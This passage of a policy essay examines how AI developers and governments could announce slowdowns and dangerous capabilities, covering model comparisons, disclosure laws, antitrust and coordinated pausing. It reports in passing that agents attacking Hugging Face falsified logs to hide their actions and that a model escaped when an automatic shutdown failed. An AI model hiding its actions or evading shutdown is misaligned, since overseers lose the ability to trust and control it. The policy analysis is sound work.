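The result plainly compares rival countries, but publishing it may have had a calming effect. DeepSeek's own tests had put V4 level with American models that were only two months old. V4 did worse on the benchmarks CAISI had committed to in advance, some of which were not public. American developers have less reason to cut corners if they think they are eight months ahead rather than two. In the 1950s, nobody could run tests like these to check Khrushchev's boast about missiles.

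The figure also matters for how long a pause could last, because Amodei wants American companies to slow down only by as much as their lead over China. But CAISI compared only released models, so it could not tell how far ahead either country's unreleased models were.

AISI tested the same DeepSeek model and described the gap differently. In July 2026 AISI reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, were as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Both models are Chinese, but AISI presented the result as a comparison between open-weight models and closed ones. Put that way, it tells defenders roughly how long they have before anyone can download a given hacking ability. (The two institutes' figures are not directly comparable, because CAISI also tested mathematics, science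 and other skills.)

### One report, two readings

The institutes jointly assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. They found that K3 "performs significantly below" the best models at hacking. On 41 flaws in the engine that runs code in the Chrome browser, K3 never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code. The best models achieved it on 20 flaws on average. In "The Last Ones", the simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

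Further down, the institutes reported that K3 had completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts, and that its safeguards had not stopped it from trying to write exploits. Mythos had become the first model to finish the simulation only about three months earlier. Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos, but Moonshot was about to let anyone download K3.

For a hospital's security staff, the second set of findings matters much more than the first, because a criminal needs only a good enough model, not the best one. The institutes presented that set last, which made it easy to miss. The Decoder's headline, *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, was about the gap, while TechInformed led with the completed attack. Lutnick posted that K3 remained behind America's leading models and that the United States continued to lead.

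The two institutes could have reported the same main findings without the word "U.S." They had switched off the closed American models' safeguards to measure their full capabilities, so readers can learn little from the comparison about what an ordinary customer could get from either country's products.

### What the law makes developers disclose

Laws increasingly require developers to report to officials. The EU AI Act places its strictest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses this risk. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and largely follows California's law, but sets a shorter deadline for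 reporting incidents.

| Law | What the public sees | What officials receive | How quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A list of models with systemic risk | Notice that a model qualifies, and reports of serious incidents | Notice within two weeks, incidents "without undue delay" |
| California's SB 53 | The developer's safety framework, and a summary of its risk assessments for each new model | Reports of critical safety incidents, and summaries of the risks from internal use | Model summary by release, incidents within 15 days (24 hours if lives are in imminent danger), internal use normally every three months |
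| New York's RAISE Act | The developer's safety framework | Reports of safety incidents | Incidents within 72 hours |

None of these laws requires a developer to announce when a model crosses a capability threshold. The European notice depends on computing power, not dangerous abilities. In California, a developer must publish its thresholds in its framework, but the public learns a new model's results only when the company releases the model. State officials learn earlier about models used internally, which shortens the deployment lag for them but not for rivals.

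The laws also don't require a company to tell the public that it has paused or restarted training, so none of them would have made OpenAI announce its October restart sooner.

California's definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of model weights and loss of control over a model count only if someone dies or is injured. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can also count, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. According to a Reuters account cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified logs to hide what they were doing, so that attack might have qualified. But OpenAI publicly took responsibility soon after learning of the attack, well within the 15-day deadline, which would have mattered more if the company had wanted to keep quiet.

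A routine duty to disclose probably makes disclosure less dramatic, because a rival cannot read much into one developer publishing a risk summary, or into the timing, if every large developer has to publish one with every new model. Critics would also find it harder to call the summary a publicity stunt. The duty removes some of the advantage that xAI had when it released Grok 4 without any safety information.

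A legally required warning may be more alarming than a voluntary one because people have more reason to believe it. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company that reports a dangerous capability under that rule reveals little about its good intentions, since it had no choice, but its rivals can be more confident that the capability exists. They might then speed up more than they would after a voluntary warning, which they could dismiss as marketing.

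There is little evidence on which effect is stronger. Anthropic's training delay made headlines after Amodei's essay, not when the company's prospectus reportedly mentioned a delay in October. This fits the idea that people pay less attention to compulsory disclosures. But the essay and the prospectus may refer to different delays, and an essay by a chief executive who is also asking Congress for a law would attract attention anyway.

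### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, although Trump called it "morally binding".

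It did get Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, which had promised nothing after Amodei's September essay, to at least accept an outside auditor in principle. But an auditor who visits occasionally to check procedures would see much less than an evaluator with an employee's access, and would be less able to tell rivals whether a company had slowed down.

The accord contains no limit on speed, and Trump made clear he did not want one. In mid-September he said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, Axios reported. He ruled out a slowdown again after OpenAI's second pause, and on the day of the signing he vowed never to "stifle" AI.

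A company considering a slowdown would have learned from this that the government would not make competitors slow down too. Foreign governments probably gave the vow more weight than the accord, because the president has the power to carry out the vow and the accord is not binding.

### A channel with two names

Four days before the signing, at the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the United States and China had agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for warning each other about incidents. Their teams had already discussed the subject in trade consultations before the summit. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua published in China Daily, described these discussions as "candid, in-depth and constructive exchanges".

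The two governments announced the agreement in nearly identical sentences but gave it different names. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. The White House called it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and wrote that Xi seemed to like his replacement for it. China's foreign ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, but kept using its own.

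The difference could mislead officials in an emergency. Nobody is known to have built superintelligence in the specialists' sense, so an official who hears of a "super intelligence incident" may imagine something much worse than a runaway software agent.

More important details are also missing. Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, asked in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would answer at each end. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other. He also thought the channel would last only if both could protect sensitive information, since an account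 of what went wrong may reveal what a model can do.

The channel would still be useful if an American company's agents broke into Chinese infrastructure by accident, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Beijing might mistake the break-in for an attack, and a quick message could prevent that. Neither side would learn from such a message how close the other was to a dangerous capability, or whether anyone had slowed down.

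### Whether the November exchange took place

The White House had promised the next exchange "by November 2026", and the State Council "in November 2026". Early that month, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that work had begun with the establishment of the dialogue and that the two countries were setting up the warning channel. He spoke of the substantive work as still to come. According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report of his speech by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices" for testing advanced models before release.

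Trump and Xi then met for an hour on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen and discussed AI. Xi called for closer coordination to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, and Trump wanted more cooperation on AI, farm products and energy, according to 24 Chasa's Bulgarian report *Доналд Тръмп*. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes friction over American restrictions on AI chips.

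The promised exchange took place on time if a conversation between the leaders counts. Bessent had described officials or technical staff comparing their methods, but there is no confirmation of a separate session for this. The same Straits Times report gives 13 November as the date of the first meeting of the two countries' new Board of Trade.

### How China answered the calls to slow down

Chinese officials have been more willing to talk about AI's risks than about slowing its development. The Global Times dismissed Amodei's September essay as an attempt to preserve American dominance. But China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) respectfully covered a discussion at the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, about how the two governments might run their talks. Both newspapers are state-run, so the difference suggests that Beijing objects to the proposed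 slowdown more than to cooperation on safety.

Xi took a similar position in Shenzhen, asking for coordination and human control, neither of which would require Moonshot AI, DeepSeek or Z.ai to postpone a model. Trump used the summit to oppose global rules that he thought could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi sounded more cautious than Trump, but he gave up nothing by calling for coordination while Trump was refusing global rules.

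American specialists on China disagree more about how the gap between the countries affects the talks than about the talks themselves. Kyle Chan of Brookings told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in the American lead "gives him more leeway" to allow discussions. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder, VOA reported. The eight-month gap CAISI reported could support either view, because readers in Washington may consider it a comfortable lead and those in Beijing may think it is short enough to close.

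## Proposed ways to announce: private notice, joint action and outside checks

Neither the US nor the Chinese government has promised to slow its AI developers, so for now any joint slowdown would have to start with the companies. In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett described how a dangerous test result at one developer could lead all of them to stop work.

### Coordinated pausing

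The scheme has five steps:

1. Developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing it and any similar models. It also restricts access to similar models already in use and stops publishing related research.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The developer contains the model, investigates why it failed and adds safeguards.
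5. Work resumes only when the model meets a safety threshold.

The scheme is meant to keep rivals from using one developer's pause to get ahead. The developer tells rivals about the danger but withholds research that would help them reproduce it.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions.

| Version | How rivals learn of a failed test | Who enforces the pause | Who allows work to resume |
|---|---|---|---|
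| Voluntary pausing | The developer publishes its results | Nobody, apart from public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer for itself |
| Pausing agreement | The developer tells them | The other developers, through penalties in a contract | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | An auditor that tests everyone's models tells them | The auditor | The auditor |
| Required pausing | A regulator tells them | The regulator, with fines | The regulator |

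They consider voluntary pausing the weakest version and think the law should eventually require pauses. Until then, they find the mutual auditor most promising because one organisation would apply the same tests to every developer. OpenAI's restriction of Astra in August 2026 was close to voluntary pausing, except that no rival is known to have stopped similar work in response.

Companies could abuse the scheme by triggering a pause to catch up with the leader or, if they lead, to hold back their rivals. Developers could also keep improving their algorithms on small models during a pause, then combine the improvements afterwards, causing a sudden jump in capability. A company bound by contract could break it and pay the penalty.

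If each developer decides for itself when to resume, the others will probably restart before the one whose model failed. A company that expects this has a reason not to look very hard for dangerous capabilities.

### May American developers agree to slow down?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, as illegal "per se", whatever the justification. A joint pause is, in form, an agreement to stop developing and releasing products.

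*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) applies this to the four versions. Voluntary pausing carries little legal risk, because a company that pauses alone has made no agreement with a competitor. An agreement to pause carries a much higher risk. Contracts with a shared auditor are easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still restrict another's output. A statute requiring the pause would largely remove the problem, because companies that obeyed it would not be conspiring.

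Safety is a weak defence against an antitrust claim. In a 1978 case, the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that competing on price would endanger the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic when the danger is catastrophic, but a company could spend years in court finding out, and would risk triple damages.

He also points out that the features that make a pause effective, such as commitments, notification, verification and penalties, also prove that an agreement exists. This is awkward for conditional commitments, because "We will slow down if you do" can sound like an offer for a rival to accept, and that same quality makes it useful in Fudenberg and Koh's model. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, contrasts a promise to slow down collectively with a promise to fund safety research together while each company sets its own timetable.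 Joint research is legally safer, but it does not assure anyone that a rival will slow down.

Public statements can also lead to lawsuits. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They claim the companies coordinated largely through the essay and the other leaders' same-day replies (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The subscribers accept that a company may slow down by itself. They also don't object to companies asking the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

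In November a judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the case (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). The ruling does not settle whether there was an agreement, which may be hard to prove because Musk and Hassabis did not commit their companies to anything. But the suit gives lawyers a reason to tell chief executives not to reply to a rival's call for restraint.

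In November, four non-profits sued five developers, asking a California court to stop them from building or deploying new models, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*.

Federal officials have shown little interest in an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an exemption, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law leaves room for cooperation on safety and offered to meet any lab with a concern, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*.

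The companies have not all asked for the same thing. Amodei wanted a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", while OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported in October that AI companies had asked for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. Much of the disagreement comes from treating safety talks and agreements about speed as one question. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* argues that companies can already do more joint safety work than the debate suggests, but that does not make it safe for them to agree on a pace.

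Most of the experts who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but thought official guidance would help. One form of guidance is a business review letter, in which the Justice Department says whether it intends to challenge a company's plan. These letters often take months and do not stop private lawsuits like the subscribers'. The department published guidance on AI on 3 December, but *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) describes the memo as being about internal controls and criminal misconduct.

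A bill introduced in Congress on 23 July would give companies firmer protection. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, whose authors' institute advised on the bill, it would cover coordinated delays in developing or releasing AI if they address one of six listed risks, including biological weapons and loss of control. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department first and, if sued, prove that they had acted in good faith and only to reduce the risk. Until Congress passes such a law, each American developer may slow down by itself, but agreeing to slow down together would carry serious legal risk.

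### Warning officials and defenders first

A developer can give a confidential warning without needing an agreement with its competitors. It tells a government institute and the people who can fix the affected systems before it tells the public. This gives defenders more time before attackers and rivals learn about the capability.

Parts of this already exist, such as the voluntary 30-day government review before release. OpenAI also released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners first, at the government's request. Just Security argues that officials may need more time or access to models at an earlier stage. But a company might fall behind if it alone offered extra time, and companies that offered it together would risk an antitrust case.

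A limited release also delays distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a better one. But if several companies have similar models, a competitor needs access to only one of them, so the delay ends when the least careful company releases its model.

Government reactions can also discourage future warnings. American officials' concerns about Mythos and Fable led to 18 days of export controls on the two models, and a company that expects such controls may report less or later. The defenders who receive a warning may also be the company's competitors, as Google was in Project Glasswing, and organisations outside the chosen group get no extra time to prepare. A legal duty to report would make warnings depend less on companies' goodwill, but California's reports on internal use normally come only every three months, too slow for a flaw that attackers could soon find.

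### What developers tell each other

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, gives competitors a place to exchange warnings privately. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported that three of the founders were using it to detect distillation by Chinese companies. The Forum's director, Chris Meserole, later testified that members had not discussed how to counter distillation because of antitrust concerns, and had been cautious even about discussing how to identify it.

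Mondaq suggests following a 2014 policy in which the Justice Department and the FTC told companies that sharing technical information about cyberattacks was unlikely to break the law. By analogy, AI developers could probably share model vulnerabilities, incident reports and defensive techniques. They would take a greater legal risk by discussing their models' capabilities, release dates, training investment or speed of development.

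This fits the models of racing fairly well, because a warning that omits capabilities and release dates also reveals less about a company's position. But a company that wants to match a rival's slowdown needs to know how fast the rival is moving, and antitrust law makes that risky to discuss. The Forum is therefore better suited to sharing warnings than to checking whether a company has slowed down.

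It also reaches only its members, which now include Amazon and Meta as well as the founders, but not SpaceXAI or the smaller developers. Even direct cooperation between two labs has been limited. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models they had already released. Lawfare suggests that legal fears may have been the reason.

### Publishing the restart rule in advance

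In June Anthropic wrote that a credible pause has to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". A company that publishes all three before it tests a model makes its later announcements easier to check. Rivals can estimate when a pause will end. The company would also find it hard to use a pause to excuse a late training run, or to end one in response to a competitor's release.

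Alaga and Schuett suggest that the standard should be stricter for resuming training than for avoiding a pause. If a developer paused training because a model succeeded in 50 percent of simulated attacks, the developer should not be able to resume once the rate falls to 49 percent. The model might first have to pass a wider and more demanding set of tests.

A developer could train its model to pass those tests without making it safer, so some of them have to stay secret. The published rule may also miss the danger that appears. GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, failed because of how it behaved rather than what it could do. Pachocki's proposed perplexity limit cannot yet serve as such a rule because it has no number.

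Release dates are easier for outsiders to check than test results. *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* proposes that developers publish a minimum gap between their frontier releases and lengthen it each time, for example by two weeks, up to a limit of 12 or 24 weeks. But a company could continue training and using its models internally while it waited, so the delay between finishing a model and releasing it would grow with every release.

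### Evaluators inside the company

An evaluator embedded in a company can confirm things the company cannot prove by itself, such as the day a training run stopped. Similarly, American bank supervisors work inside large banks, with broad access to data and staff. Holland & Knight point out that embedding evaluators does not require competitors to coordinate.

An evaluator's access determines what it can confirm. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes a range of access, from asking the company a set of questions, through employee-level access, to directly measuring how a data centre uses its computing power. More access makes a hidden training run easier to find, but it also gives the evaluator more secrets to protect, and the evaluator may have weaker security than the company it is checking.

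The evaluator also needs the right to tell outsiders what it finds. Alaga and Schuett propose a standard contract clause that would let an auditor notify other developers of a failed test. They also warn that an auditor may test a different model from the one the company releases, as happened with GPT-4. A fingerprint of the tested model's weights would reveal whether the company had released a different one. The scope of the evaluation matters too. METR and Redwood Research, for example, found weaknesses at OpenAI but had not verified the fixes.

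### The AI Futures Project's plan for one country

The AI Futures Project would have the US government pace every American frontier developer. It published its plan a week after the July open letter on pacing and called its ideas tentative. It describes four possible rules:

- **A temporary halt.** Companies stop improving their models, for instance by spending all their computing power on serving customers.
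- **Fixed shares of computing.** Companies spend at least 70 percent on serving customers and 25 percent on safety research that they publish, which leaves 5 percent for making models more capable.
- **An age limit.** Only models that finished training at least nine months earlier may help with AI research.
- **A risk limit.** Outside assessors estimate the chance that each company will cause an existential catastrophe, and the company has to stay below a maximum, such as 1 percent a month.

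The fixed shares of computing power would produce the least provocative announcements. An auditor who reports that a company spent 71 percent of its computing power on customers tells rivals that the company is following the rule, but almost nothing about how good its models are. The auditor also doesn't have to decide what counts as safety research. If a company spends part of the safety share on capabilities, it pays the whole cost and has to publish the results for its competitors. But researchers may avoid the company's best code because they would have to publish that too. Their work may then become less relevant to the company's newest models.

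The nine-month age limit is three times the longest initial wait Amodei proposed in November. It would probably also bring models to the public earlier, before they helped build their successors.

The group considers the risk limit the best rule if the government can run it well, because it rewards a company for becoming safer and not just slower. But the limit depends on the assessors' judgement, so a government could use it to punish a company it disliked. Even with a 1 percent monthly limit, the total risk could also grow large. If three companies each ran an independent risk of 1 percent a month, their combined risk would reach about 40 percent in 17 months and 60 percent in 30. The group's example aims for around 40 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed, so the monthly limit would have to fall if the slowdown lasted much longer than 17 months.

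The group estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months. If the United States stopped, the group thinks China would need longer than that to catch up, about a year, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models. The United States could speed up again if China came close. But nobody can check the one-year estimate in advance, and a government planning to speed up again would need to know quickly how far Chinese developers had got.

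### One announcement, step by step

Suppose a lab tests an unreleased model and finds, before anything has gone wrong, that it can break into a widely used kind of server without human help. The lab stops training the model and using it internally, then tells people in this order. The dates are invented except the last, which uses the longest delay Anthropic allowed itself for the flaws Mythos found.

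| Day | Who hears | What the lab tells them | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its embedded evaluator | All the results, and access to the computing logs | Nothing |
| 2 | A government testing institute | The results and the planned safeguards, with access to the model | Training methods |
| 2 | The people who maintain the server software | The flaws, and how an attacker could use them | How the model compares with others |
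| 7 | Other developers, through the Forum and the institute | The kind of attack, a test for it and the defences that work | Scores, release plans and the pause |
| 14 | The public | What has stopped, why, and what will allow a restart | Unpatched flaws, scores and methods |
| Restart | The public and rivals together | Which condition the lab has met, and who confirmed it | Methods and release plans |
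| 135 | The public | The flaws and the test results | Methods |

The lab tells the software's maintainers on the same day as the government because only the maintainers can fix the software, and an intelligence agency might prefer to leave a flaw unfixed so that it can use it. Everyone told early has to promise to keep the news confidential and, if the lab's shares trade publicly, not to buy or sell them.

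Rivals hear before the public because their own models may have the same ability. The notice includes the test, so they can check their models without learning the lab's score. The institute can pass the notice to developers outside the Forum without naming the lab, though a well-informed rival may guess which lab it is. The notice does not mention the lab's pause. Alaga and Schuett recommend leaving out such plans because a private message about pausing could look like an attempt to reach an agreement.

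On day 14 the lab could publish this:

> We found in tests that an unreleased model can break into well-protected servers without human help. We know of no incident in which it did so. On 1 March we stopped training this model and using it inside the company. We have not stopped work on other models. We will resume training and using this model once outside testers have spent 30 days trying to get past our new controls and failed. Our embedded evaluator has confirmed that the training run has stopped and will report the day it restarts. We made this decision alone. We will publish the test results by 13 July.

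The statement gives no benchmark scores, comparison with other models, forecast or launch date. Unlike Anthropic's Mythos announcement, it doesn't mention a national lead. Rivals will still conclude that the lab has a strong model, but they will not learn how strong it is or which training methods produced it. The lab should draft the statement on day 1 so that it can publish early if the news leaks on day 5.

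### The case against managing the message

For two weeks, most people who run the affected servers would not know they were in danger, while a small group decided what to tell them. Independent researchers would wait months for the results. Alaga and Schuett themselves see value in a "public commentary period", when the wider research community could examine test results and object before a release. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the AI company Cohere, raised a related objection to Amodei's waiver, arguing that "a small group of commercially aligned companies" should not write the rules for AI under its protection.

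The reply about unpatched flaws is convincing, because publishing them immediately would help attackers before most defenders could act, but it does not justify withholding everything else. The lab can fix the publication date in advance and release hashes of the withheld documents, as Anthropic did with Mythos. It can also shorten the two weeks if attackers seem close to finding the flaws on their own.

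Calm wording can also mislead. Readers might assume that the lab's existing products are harmless, when they may have a weaker version of the same ability. Without scores, nobody outside the lab can tell whether the model barely crossed the threshold or went far beyond it. A lab that leaves out scores to avoid provoking its rivals also avoids difficult questions from customers and regulators.

A lab can reduce this problem by disclosing how its safeguards failed, even if it says little about how capable its models are. OpenAI did this in September, when it admitted that the automatic shutdown had failed after its model escaped. The public needed to know that, and competitors learned little from it about the model's capabilities. Such disclosures could lead rivals to take more risks, as people did in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment after seeing a rival take one. But if a lab hides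 its failures, other developers can't learn from them and may repeat them.

The lab would still choose how to describe its own conduct. The embedded evaluator could publish a separate account on the same day, including anything important the lab left out, if the evaluator's contract lets it publish without the lab's approval.
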